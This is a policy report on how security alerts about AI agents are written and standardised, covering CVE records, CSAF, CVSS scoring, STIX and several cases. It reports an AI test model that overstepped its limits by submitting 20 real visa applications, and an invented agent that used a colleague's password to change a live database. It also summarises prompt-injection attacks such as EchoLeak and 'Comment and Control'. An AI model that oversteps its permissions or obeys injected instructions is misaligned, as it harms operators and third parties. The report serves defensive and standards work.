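# Standards for Publishing AI-Agent Security Alerts: Who Sets Them and What a Common Format Would Need

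## What a security alert is and how AI agents figure in one

A security alert is a published notice of a threat, flaw or incident, with advice on how to respond, for people who defend computer systems. Software makers, government agencies and security firms have issued alerts for decades, mostly about flaws in ordinary programs. They now also issue them about AI agents, which are systems that use an AI model to pursue a goal by taking actions through tools, such as running code or browsing the web. As of December 2026, there is no agreement on what an alert about an agent must contain, how soon it must be published or who should maintain the rules.

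On 30 November 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), reporting that attackers were using AI agents to automate stages of their break-ins. The alert names five software frameworks they used: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. It doesn't say which AI models drive these frameworks, or list file names or internet addresses that would tell, for example, a hospital's security officer that one had already been inside her network. Its advice to patch promptly, take systems off the open internet and store logs safely is sound but general. The closest it comes to giving signs of an attack is mentioning bursts of high-volume activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. CISA wrote of "numerous" incidents, but *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI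 attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies attackers had hit.

She could find out more by following the links, one of which leads to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), dated 13 November. It explains that ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to outside ones, including Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Kimi. DeepSeek Flash models dominated on the attackers' copies that researchers analysed. The overview also describes, phase by phase, what intruders did with the framework. Two US agencies therefore wrote about overlapping threats in the same month, and a reader of only one would miss much of what the other reported.

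CISA's brevity is defensible for some readers, but others need the facts it left out. The agency wrote that these frameworks change only the speed and scale of attacks, not the methods attackers use or the flaws they exploit. If that is right, a hospital that fixes its known vulnerabilities has little need to know which model an attacker is using. But speed alone changes what a defender must do. The FBI described intrusions that went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, which leaves little time for a person to notice and approve a response. And an AI company cannot look for abusive accounts on its own service without some idea of which models and methods to search for.

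### What an alert is for

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes security alerts in its *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* as brief technical notifications, usually for human readers, about current vulnerabilities and other security issues. The issuers it lists include national response teams, industry sharing groups, product makers' security teams, commercial security firms and independent researchers. AI companies began issuing alerts later. In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) count OpenAI's reports on misuse of its models and Anthropic's account of a 2025 espionage campaign among the early alerts about agents. They expect AI companies and other providers of agent infrastructure to become the main issuers because they can see misuse that others cannot.

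A security team, often a small one, receives the alert. NIST advises it to check whether the source is trustworthy, then whether the alert applies to anything the organisation runs, and then how much damage an attack could do and how disruptive a fix would be. The team may then install a patch, change a setting or write a detection rule so that its monitoring tools flag matching activity. Private sharing groups can supply the same kind of information, but public alerts are also open to organisations that may be unable to join one, such as a small clinic abroad. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that joining takes money and expertise, and that many groups admit members from only one country or a few allied ones.

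NIST also lists what alerts usually contain: a summary and a fuller description, the platforms affected, the likely impact, a severity rating, fixes or workarounds, references, and dates. This list suits a flaw in a product better than it suits an attacker's agent. The victim's software goes under "platforms affected", but there is no separate place for the attacker's model and framework, so each author either works them into the description or leaves them out.

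### Alerts, reports to authorities, and alarms

An advisory is an alert about a flaw in a product. The product's maker or a coordinating body usually issues it, mainly to list the affected versions and provide a fix. A threat report, such as the FBI's notice on ARTEX, describes whom attackers target, how they work and what traces they leave. NIST reserves the term "security alert" for short notices and treats longer threat intelligence reports as a separate type, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues use the term for both. The wider use makes sense for agents because much of what AI companies have published takes the form of threat reports.

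A company may also report an incident privately to a regulator or another authority, either because the law requires it or by choice. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one such case. Anthropic was testing a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. In May and August 2026, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Anthropic reported the episode to the government and, in October, disclosed it publicly. A private report can contain names, raw logs and trade secrets that no company would put in a public notice, so somebody usually has to write a separate public version.

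An alarm, finally, is the signal that a monitoring tool raises inside one organisation when it detects a likely attack there. Security staff often call this an "alert" too, and official glossaries use the word in both senses. The US Election Assistance Commission's *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2017) defines an alert as notification of a specific attack on an organisation's systems, while NIST's glossary defines it as a published notice. The difference matters for standards because public alerts, which are advisories and threat reports, go to strangers who have only the text. Staff who receive an alarm can inspect the machine in question, and an authority that receives a private report can telephone the company.

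### The parts of an agent

The term "AI agent" covers several pieces of technology, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, separates into layers in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). The model is the trained AI. It takes in text and other data and produces output, but cannot open a file or a website on its own. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and permissions, and records what it does. To get something done, the model produces a request in a set form, known as a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. If the permissions allow, the harness runs the tool call and passes the result back to the model, which then makes its next request. A long task may take hundreds of these rounds.

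In these terms, ARTEX is a harness, or close to one, and its user supplies the model, so an attacker can swap one model for another and keep everything else. Identifying the AI used in an attack therefore means naming at least the harness and the model, and both may need a version number.

The evidence is divided the same way. A company that serves a model over the internet can keep records of requests and replies, but it has no such records if the attacker downloaded an open model and ran it privately. Whoever operates the harness has the log of tool calls. The victim sees what arrived over the network and what changed on its machines. A complete account of an attack may need all of this evidence, and often no single author will have it all.

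### Three kinds of event

An agent can figure in a security alert in three quite different roles, which invented examples make easier to tell apart.

- **An attacker uses an agent.** A criminal gives an agent the web address of a regional bank and tells it to find a way in and copy the customer records.
- **An attacker subverts an agent.** A fake invoice contains a line of white text on a white background, and the accounts agent that reads it pays the money into the attacker's bank account.
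- **An agent acts uninstructed.** An engineer asks an agent to repair a slow test, and the agent, lacking the permission it needs, finds a colleague's stored password and changes the live database.

The invoice trick is a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the agent will act for the attacker. The password episode is a control incident, in which an agent breaches the limits set for it by taking significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed.

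| | Who needs the warning | Remedy | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses an agent | Organisations with the same weaknesses as the victim; companies whose models the attacker used | Targets close the holes and cancel stolen passwords; AI companies shut the attacker's accounts | Internet addresses, commands, the order and pace of the attack, the model and framework |
| Attacker subverts an agent | Everyone who runs the same agent with similar access | The maker strengthens the product; owners restrict what the agent can read and do | The hidden instructions and where they sat, the product version, the agent's permissions, the tool calls that followed |
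| Agent acts uninstructed | The operator, any outsider whose systems the agent touched, and others who run the same model | The operator stops the agent and tightens its limits; the developer changes the model or harness | The original instructions, the limits in force, the full record of tool calls, the model version |

An alert about an AI agent should cover permissions in more detail than an ordinary advisory does. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an email agent that follows a hidden instruction to collect sensitive messages and forward them to an attacker. The attack works only because the agent can read mail from strangers, access private data and send messages out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents the theft, even if the model still follows the hidden instruction. An alert that gave the product and version but not the permissions would needlessly alarm owners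 whose agents lack one of them, and it would not show other owners which setting to change.

Control incidents differ most from the familiar pattern because they involve no attacker, so there is no hostile address to block. Other developers could still learn from the agent's behaviour in the visa applications, where it could not finish a practice task, so it looked for the real version and found it. The practical response is to cut a test environment off from the live internet, or at least from sites where a submission has real effects.

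Some incidents fit more than one row of the table. In the "s1ngularity" attack of September 2025, which Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, attackers hijacked their targets' agents and used them to manage the theft of data, so the agents were both subverted agents and attacking agents.

Official and industry bodies also classify incidents differently. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of NIST workshop slides, proposed two categories: attacks on AI systems, and harm from their misuse or malfunction. The second includes both a state's use of AI in a hacking campaign and a chatbot's invented facts. The Frontier Model Forum lists prompt injection among the causes of "misaligned agent actions", whereas NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) excludes it from control incidents because the agent was following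 someone's instructions, even if they were an attacker's. (US agencies now write "super intelligence", or SI, where most others write AI.) The hijacked email agent is thus a misaligned action for the Forum but an ordinary cyberattack for the agencies, so their incident counts can't meaningfully be added together.

Anthropic and Microsoft both argued that existing federal definitions of an incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's (2026) review of comments sent to NIST. The main federal definition covers events that jeopardise information or systems "without lawful authority", and it is unclear whether this includes an agent using access that its owner gave it. However, the definition also covers violations of security policy, which would include at least some of these events.

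### Traces, methods and labels

An indicator of compromise is a concrete trace of an attack, such as an IP address, a domain name or a file hash (a short code computed from a file's contents that identifies it). The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a notice dated 5 December, lists 102 IP addresses and an example of the name an ARTEX tool may give itself when it contacts a website, "artex-auth-pentest". Defenders can search their logs for these indicators within minutes. But the FBI warned them to check the addresses before blocking any, because a cloud provider may have since reassigned an address to a harmless customer. It also noted that attackers may falsify the name.

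Tactics, techniques and procedures, or TTPs, describe how an attacker works. For example, an alert might say that the attacker exploits a flaw in a public-facing application, then adds new credentials to a cloud account. That description stays true when the attacker moves to a new address. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want agent alerts to prioritize TTPs because a capable agent can change its low-level traces quickly but cannot so easily change the steps its goal requires. However, a method is harder to search for than an address, and legitimate administrators do some of the same things.

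The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of labels that tell recipients how widely they may share information. TLP:RED restricts it to named recipients. TLP:AMBER permits limited distribution, and AMBER+STRICT keeps it within the recipient's organisation. According to the encyclopedia entry *Traffic Light Protocol*, GREEN allows sharing within a community but not on the public internet, and CLEAR allows unrestricted sharing. To share more widely than the label permits, a recipient must ask the source, a rule already in version 1.0 of FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*. The FBI marked its ARTEX notice TLP:CLEAR. An author might also issue a fuller version of such a notice under AMBER that includes details useful to an attacker.

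Under coordinated disclosure, a person who finds a flaw tells the product's maker privately, and the two publish once the maker has a fix ready or an agreed time has run out. The delay protects users from attackers who would otherwise learn of the flaw before it was fixed. This convention works fairly well for flaws in agent products, although a maker may have no complete fix for prompt injection. It is poorly suited to cases where a criminal is already using an agent, because there may be no flaw to fix and waiting to publish leaves other potential targets unwarned.

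A machine-readable format puts each fact in an alert into a labelled field, so that software can process the alert without a person reading it first. If the field for the affected version contains "4.2", a program can compare it with the organisation's list of installed software and automatically open a repair task. NIST describes copying indicators out of prose by hand as slow, tedious and error-prone. Existing formats for ordinary software include the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) for advisories and Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX) for describing threats and attackers. CSAF advisories can refer to flaws by their identifiers in the public CVE catalogue.

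### What a standard is, and what a steward does

A standard is a written agreement on how to do something the same way. For alerts, it would set which facts an author must give, what each term means, which values a field may hold and perhaps how soon to publish. Most such standards are voluntary, though a law or a contract can make one binding. The definitions matter as much as the fields. If two companies both report that an attack was "80% automated", but one counts commands and the other counts hours of labour, their figures aren't comparable even if they appear in the same field.

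The steward is the body that maintains the standard and decides how it changes. The Traffic Light Protocol's steward is FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, which has a special interest group that manages the definitions, translations and revisions. In August 2022 FIRST released version 2.0, which renamed the WHITE label CLEAR and added AMBER+STRICT, and it gave users until the end of that year to stop using version 1.0. Without a steward, some organisations would still be using WHITE, others would have invented their own stricter AMBER, and recipients would have to guess what the labels meant.

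A steward would have more work maintaining a standard for agents than maintaining five labels. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that "AI agent" has no settled definition, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect the list of useful evidence to change as researchers learn what agents leave behind. They still want work on a standard to start promptly, before each company settles into its own format, and they want a steward that is free to revise the standard often.

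## Vulnerability advisories: CVE records and the CSAF format

Advisories have more developed standards than other kinds of security alert. A flaw in a widely used product normally gets an identifier, a public record and a severity score, and the maker may also publish a machine-readable document about it. In 2025 Microsoft followed this process for EchoLeak, a flaw in its AI assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. EchoLeak allowed a prompt injection, so it is a good test of whether rules written for ordinary software can describe what goes wrong in an agent.

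### From discovery to identifier

Copilot answers an employee's question by retrieving emails and documents that seem relevant and passing them to a model. Aim Labs, the research arm of the firm Aim Security, found that an attacker could exploit this by sending the employee one email. If Copilot later retrieved that email alongside confidential files, hidden instructions in it could make the model copy text from the files into an image address that led to the attacker. The employee's browser would fetch the image automatically, sending the text out of the company without anyone clicking on anything. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how the attack got past several defences in turn, including a classifier meant to recognise injected instructions and a filter meant to remove links.

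Aim Labs privately reported the vulnerability to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. No rule specifies what a private report must contain. At a CVE Program (2026) forum on AI-enabled discovery, speakers asked for reports to include a proof of concept, tests and, where possible, a proposed patch.

The flaw also needed an identifier so that everyone discussing it could refer to the same one. The CVE Program authorises organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to assign identifiers and publish the matching records. There are more than 530 CNAs, including software makers, researchers and national response teams (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). The program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the first opportunity to assign an identifier to the CNA whose declared scope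 fits best, usually the product's maker. Microsoft is a CNA for its own products, and EchoLeak received the identifier CVE-2025-32711.

A maker cannot block an identifier by ignoring a flaw that is already public. If it declines or fails to answer within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If one does, the Root has 72 more hours to have another authority assign the identifier. Once an authority makes an identifier public, it should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72.

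These deadlines start only at publication. The rules do not limit how long a maker may take to fix a flaw or keep it private, so the five months between Aim Labs' report and the public notice did not break them. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June 2025, the same day the researchers published their account.

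### The record and the score

A CVE record is short. The table sets the program's main required contents beside what they amount to for EchoLeak.

| Required content | EchoLeak |
|---|---|
| At least one product marked "affected" or "unknown", identified by details such as maker, name, version or date | Microsoft 365 Copilot, made by Microsoft; no version that a customer could look up |
| Type or cause of the flaw | Command injection, in Microsoft's description |
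| A description in English | "AI command injection in M365 Copilot", through which an unauthorised attacker can disclose information over a network |
| At least one public reference other than the record itself | Microsoft's advisory |
| A tag, if every affected product exists only as a hosted service | "exclusively-hosted-service" |

Records should also name the fixed versions and classify the cause using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of flaw. The rules don't require a severity score, though many authorities supply one.

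The usual score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns judgements about a flaw into a number from 0 to 10. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives EchoLeak's score as 9.3, which counts as critical. In version 3.1 of the system, a scorer answers eight questions. Four concern how hard the attack is: whether it works over a network, how complex it is, what privileges it needs and whether a user must do something. Three concern the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The last, called scope, is whether the damage extends beyond the component that contains the flaw.

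An attack like this one works over a network (0.85), has low complexity (0.77), and needs no privileges (0.85) or action by the user (0.85). The formula multiplies these values together and by 8.22, giving 3.89 for exploitability. A high loss of confidentiality (0.56), a low loss of integrity (0.22) and no loss of availability combine to 1 − (0.44 × 0.78) = 0.657, which another formula converts to an impact of 4.72. If the damage crosses into other components, the score is 1.08 × (3.89 + 4.72), which rounds up to 9.3.

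A scorer who decided that the damage stayed inside Copilot and that the attack altered nothing would give the same flaw a 7.5, moving it from "critical" to "high". Both judgements are harder to make for an assistant that reads from many systems than for a program with clear boundaries.

### The CSAF document and the VEX statement

A company that uses thousands of products cannot read every advisory, so some vendors also publish theirs in the machine-readable CSAF format. A CSAF 2.0 document must give its category, the CSAF version, a title, the publisher's name and type, and a web address that identifies the publisher. For tracking, it must also include an identifier, a status, its own version number, a revision history, and the dates of the first and current releases.

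CSAF sets additional requirements for each type of document in what it calls profiles. The security advisory profile requires a list of vulnerabilities and a product tree, which is a hierarchy of makers, products and versions. Each vulnerability needs an explanatory note and a status for the products concerned.

A product's status often matters more to the reader than the description of the flaw. Suppose a hospital has 40 programs that contain the same flawed component for reading image files. Some never use the faulty part, and the hospital would waste time patching those urgently. A VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement lets each supplier give its product one of four statuses: affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. In CSAF's VEX profile, a supplier that answers "affected" must say what the customer should do, and one that answers "not affected" must say why.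 The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) describes a pilot, running since April 2026, that explores how suppliers could add similar information about upstream flaws to CVE records.

For EchoLeak, the statement would list one product, with the status "fixed". Software reading the file would have no installed version to check against it and no repair task to open. The customer might still read it to find out whether an attacker had taken her company's data before May 2025 and which logs could show it. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, but neither the CVE rules nor the CSAF profiles require a maker to give the period of exposure or explain how it checked. A maker could close part of this gap without a new format by stating when the vulnerable service was running,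 since the CVE rules already allow dates to identify an affected product.

CSAF also has a profile for responses to security incidents, which requires little beyond a general note and an external reference. An AI company could already use it to publish a control incident. But the model, harness, permissions and tool calls would have to go into free text, where another organisation's software could not reliably find them.

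### What the fields cannot hold

The standard CVE record can work for prompt-injection flaws. The GitLab record reproduced in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* covers CVE-2024-3303, which let an attacker use prompt injection to steal the contents of a private issue. The flaw affected versions from 16.0 up to but not including 17.6.5, along with two later ranges. Administrators who run GitLab on their own machines can check their version against that list and upgrade. The EchoLeak record therefore lacks a version because Microsoft hosts the product, not because the flaw involves prompt injection. Records for agents will often have the same gap, because many agents depend on a model or service that the provider can change without the customer installing anything.

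A more basic difficulty is that an agent's behaviour varies. The security firm Zafran points out that the same prompt can yield different outputs, and that safety also depends on outside data, tools and permissions. CVSS 3.1 has only two values for attack complexity, low and high, and describes "low" as a case where the attacker can expect repeatable success. An injection that works in three attempts out of ten fits neither value well, because a single attempt is unreliable but an attacker can easily send ten emails. The record also has no required field for the number of trials, the success rate or the exact model tested. Without these details, a customer who can't reproduce the attack cannot tell whether the provider has fixed the flaw or her attempts just happened to fail.

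The cause may also be spread across several parts. EchoLeak needed the attacker's text to enter the retrieved data, the model to follow it, a classifier to miss it, and the surrounding software to let the resulting address through. The CVE rules allow a record to list more than one cause and encourage authors to name the affected components, but they provide no way to record the order in which the parts failed or which of them the maker changed. The problem extends beyond AI. At the CVE Program's forum, Saeed Abbasi of the security firm Qualys asked for records that better capture chains of vulnerabilities. It matters particularly for agents. If Microsoft had repaired only the link filter, the model could still obey a hidden instruction and send the data out by another route, and the status would be "fixed", just as it would after a fuller repair.

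It is also unclear how many flaws to count. Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Under the CVE rules, products that share a weakness get separate identifiers if there is a secure way to use the underlying technology, and a single identifier if there isn't. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can securely give a language model both private data and a stranger's text. Where an authority is uncertain, the rules recommend separate identifiers, which helps customers find their own product but hides the common cause.

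### Which agent flaws qualify

The CVE rules forbid an authority to decide whether to assign an identifier based solely on the type of technology, and they list artificial intelligence as an example. An agent's maker therefore cannot refuse an identifier merely because its product uses a model. The flaw must still meet the program's definition of a vulnerability, which requires a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability.

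Several of the detailed rules apply to agents, although they were written mostly for other software. For example, if an email agent by default forwards messages without asking permission, and its documentation doesn't mention this, an authority should normally treat the default as a vulnerability. It should not treat the same behaviour as a vulnerability if an owner switches it on through a well-documented setting.

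A rule on imperfect defences is more open to dispute. Bypassing a detection technique that is widely known to be imperfect should not by itself count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. A maker could argue that its injection classifier is such a technique and that a new way past it needs no identifier. That argument would have been weak for EchoLeak, which also exposed private data. It is stronger when a researcher shows only that a model followed a hidden instruction.

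The CVE Program's AI Working Group has tried to clarify such cases. According to minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the group presented a draft playbook in October 2025 covering prompt injection, among other problems, and emphasised that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. NVIDIA similarly argues that identifiers should generally go to applications and frameworks, and that application designers should mitigate statistical properties of a model, such as memorised training data or susceptibility to adversarial inputs.

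This view has a practical advantage, because an application usually has a maker who can change it and users who can update it. But it can leave a model's own contribution to a vulnerability unrecorded. If ten products use the same model and a new release of that model is easier to hijack, all ten makers need to know, even if each product also has its own weakness. If the only CVE record covers one product, the other nine makers may not learn from it that their products are affected too.

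CVE mostly excludes attackers' agents and control incidents. Its rules bar identifiers for general-purpose malicious code, and an attack framework that works as its author intended has no flaw to record. Control incidents lack an attacker, though a missing barrier that allowed one of these incidents might qualify if an attacker could also exploit it. Authorities also should not assign identifiers to products that were never publicly available, which applies to agents still under test, like the model that submitted the visa applications.

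### Agent flaws fixed without an advisory

In June 2024, Microsoft announced that it would issue CVE identifiers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install. EchoLeak was a flaw of this kind. Other agent flaws have received less publicity.

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed an attack he called "Comment and Control", developed with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that it worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. All three work inside GitHub, where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. An attacker could write instructions in a comment or the title of a proposed change, and an agent that read them could reveal the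 secret keys it used to reach other services.

All three companies paid Guan bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. According to a summary on the news aggregator daily.dev, Anthropic paid $100, GitHub paid $500 and Google paid an undisclosed sum. According to the same summary, none of them assigned a CVE identifier or published an advisory, which left users of older versions unaware of the risk.

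The case for an advisory is stronger here than for EchoLeak, because Copilot's users received the fix automatically, whereas a programmer may keep an older version of a GitHub tool for months and has to be told to replace it. Under the CVE rules, an authority should disclose a vulnerability and assign it an identifier if it could cause significant harm or if others need to act, but this is only a recommendation. A company can also decide that no vulnerability exists by attributing the flaw to how a customer configured the tool or to a general limitation of language models.

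Bounty programmes can also keep flaws from being published by making payment conditional on confidentiality. Under the August 2026 revision of the CVE rules, authorities must offer a way to request an identifier without accepting terms that would restrict assigning it or publishing the record. If an authority doesn't, it loses its right to decide first, and the researcher can go to another authority. The rule makes it easier for a determined researcher to get a record published, but it doesn't oblige a maker to announce a flaw that the researcher has agreed to keep private.

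By August 2026 the CVE Program had made OpenAI and Anthropic temporary numbering authorities, able to assign identifiers to vulnerabilities that their models discover in certain software. The program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets a six-month trial and requires reproducible evidence, human validation and notice to suppliers before disclosure. Participants may assign and publish an identifier only if the product's maker is not a numbering authority and no other authority has done so after 72 hours. Under the pilot, any public disclosure that meets the program's criteria should get an identifier, whatever its severity. This would help with flaws the companies disclose, but they still largely decide which flaws to disclose.

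### How many, and how good

The required fields in the CVE catalogue do not identify a product as an AI agent or as agent tooling, such as a Model Context Protocol server (a program that offers tools to agents through a common interface). Anyone counting flaws in these products therefore has to search for keywords or rely on the type of weakness, and the totals vary with the method.

In 2026, CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listed only 32 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427, the class for software that builds prompts in a way that lets outside input pass for the developer's instructions. This certainly undercounts prompt injection, since an authority may instead choose an older class such as command injection. In a wider search, *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used a system of AI agents to classify about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025 and judged 1.57% of them,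 or roughly 2,000, relevant to AI. About two thirds of those concerned traditional vulnerabilities. Both figures leave out flaws that never received an identifier.

The CVE catalogue is growing fast, largely because AI helps researchers find flaws. It gained 48,171 records in 2025, and in April 2026 the analyst Jerry Gamblin forecast 70,135 for that year (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, 2026). By mid-September, the 2026 count had passed 67,000 and the forecast had risen to 96,000 (O'Flaherty, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, 2026).

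Growth in the number of CVE records is not in itself evidence of greater danger. At the CVE Program's forum, Gamblin argued that CVE exists to name flaws and that only a small fraction of records require urgent action. But the growth strains the people who check reports. GitHub alone had published more than 7,000 identifiers by August 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reports, and CISA's team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time. The forum's notes also describe growing queues at the authorities of last resort, which take flaws that no other authority covers. MITRE (2026), the non-profit research organisation that runs one of them, blames the year's difficulties largely on expanded AI capabilities.

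Many CVE records are incomplete when published. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, has traditionally filled the gaps by adding severity scores, weakness types and standard product names. NIST sharply slowed this work in February 2024, and a backlog of many thousands of records built up. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026). In August 2026 NIST asked the public how it should modernise the database, according to *NIST Seeks Input on National Vulnerability Database Modernization* (Edwards, 2026).

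The most damaging omission may be a product name that software can match. Tom Alrich, who leads a working group on product identifiers, told Starks that a "huge and growing percentage" of new records lack one. Without one, a program cannot reliably tell whether a record concerns anything its owner has installed, so someone has to look it up. The problem is likely to affect agent tools more than most products, since many are new, small projects and several may share a name.

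CISA set out a plan for better CVE records in September 2026, but critics wanted figures. Caitlin Condon of the security firm VulnCheck said the program could already measure many of the proposed indicators but did not share them publicly. The CVE Consumer Working Group has since begun drafting the *CVE Data Quality Assessment Framework*, which starts from the tasks defenders perform and identifies what missing or wrong data would prevent them from doing. An alert format for AI agents could use the same method, and would probably have fewer fields that nobody fills in.

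### Who maintains the standards

A different organization manages each part of this system. According to NIST, MITRE has maintained CVE since 1999 with sponsorship from the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. A board drawn from industry, government and research approves the CVE rules. The board must give notice of changes and invite comments, and it cannot apply a new rule to records already published.

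Dependence on one government nearly halted the program in April 2025, when MITRE's contract almost expired. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program* reports that CISA extended the contract at the last minute by 11 months, to March 2026. Members of the CVE Board proposed moving the program to an independent CVE Foundation. Security Boulevard's *CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program’s ‘Quality Era’* (2025) reports their argument that a resource used around the world should not have a single government sponsor. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* instead calls for international funding and governance, with the United States leading the change.

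CISA rejected privatising the CVE program because, it said, private bodies face conflicts of interest. In August 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, a CISA branch chief, said the program was on sound financial footing. Its legal basis was less settled. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a proposal in June to write the agency's role into law through the annual defence bill. By August officials were warning that rigid rules could stop the program from adapting, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Katie Noble, a board member who works at Intel, told a conference that month that she did not think the program could keep up with the volume of reports.

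CVSS also began with the US government. In 2005, the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advised the president, released the first version and chose FIRST to maintain it. FIRST has since published several revisions, most recently version 4.0 in November 2023. Other groups have proposed scoring methods for agents.

CSAF began as an industry format, the Common Vulnerability Reporting Framework, which the Industry Consortium for Advancement of Security on the Internet (ICASI) published in 2011. ICASI's members included Cisco, IBM and Microsoft. In 2016, ICASI passed the work to OASIS, which develops open technical standards. OASIS redesigned and renamed the format, and approved CSAF 2.0 as a standard in November 2022. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adopted that version as ISO/IEC 20153 in 2025. It took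 14 years for the industry format to become an international standard, but companies could use the early versions throughout.

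## Threat intelligence: the STIX format and shared catalogues of attack techniques

CVE records and CSAF documents describe flaws in products, so they have little room for information about attackers. Defenders use other formats, chiefly STIX, to share threat intelligence, which is what they know about attackers and their methods. The malware LAMEHUG is a useful test of these formats because it requested its commands from a language model while running.

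### The LAMEHUG case

On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's national response team, CERT-UA, received reports of suspicious emails to government bodies, according to The Hacker News (2025). The senders used compromised accounts and impersonated ministry officials. Security Affairs' *LameHug* describes the attachment as a ZIP file disguised as a ministry document and containing a Python program. CERT-UA published its notice, *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025), on 17 July. It linked the activity, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a Russian state-sponsored group.

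Once a victim opened it, the program sent task descriptions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct through the Hugging Face platform. The model returned one-line Windows commands. LAMEHUG ran them to collect details of the computer and its users and to copy documents into one folder, then sent everything to the attackers' server. It was the first known malware to build AI into an attack this way, according to MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026).

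The attackers wrote the task descriptions in advance, so the model only turned them into commands. LAMEHUG therefore had much less freedom than a true agent, which chooses its next step after seeing the result of the last one.

### A threat as linked objects

STIX represents a threat as a graph of objects connected by relationships. Its main object types fit LAMEHUG fairly well.

| Object | What it describes | In the LAMEHUG case |
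|---|---|---|
| Intrusion set | Activity that analysts attribute to one group | APT28 |
| Campaign | A series of attacks on particular targets over a period | The July 2025 emails to Ukrainian officials |
| Malware | A malicious program | LAMEHUG |
| Tool | Legitimate software that attackers use | dsquery, a Windows utility for looking up accounts |
| Attack pattern | A method of attack | Emailing a malicious attachment |
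| Indicator | A pattern that defenders can search for | A file named AI_image_generator_v0.95.exe |

The objects are short pieces of structured text. The lines below describe the malware, an indicator and the relationship between them, with the identifiers shortened and some required fields left out.

```json
{ "type": "malware", "id": "malware--0c1…", "name": "LAMEHUG",
  "is_family": true, "implementation_languages": ["python"] }

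{ "type": "indicator", "id": "indicator--7a4…", "pattern_type": "stix",
  "pattern": "[file:name = 'AI_image_generator_v0.95.exe']",
  "valid_from": "2025-07-17T00:00:00Z" }

{ "type": "relationship", "relationship_type": "indicates",
  "source_ref": "indicator--7a4…", "target_ref": "malware--0c1…" }
```

A program that finds the file on a computer can follow the relationship to the malware, and from there to APT28 and its other methods. Relationships are separate objects, so people other than the original author can add them. If a bank later finds the same file, it can publish a "sighting" that points to CERT-UA's indicator and records how many times the file appeared. Authors can attach a confidence score from 0 to 100 to a relationship, so CERT-UA's moderate confidence about APT28 would become 50 on the standard's scale.

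The standard suggests values for many fields, so that one author doesn't write "Energy" where another writes "Energy Sector". OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025) lets authors use their own values if the list is an open vocabulary, but not if it is an enumeration. Authors can also put a Traffic Light Protocol label on an object or on a single field within it.

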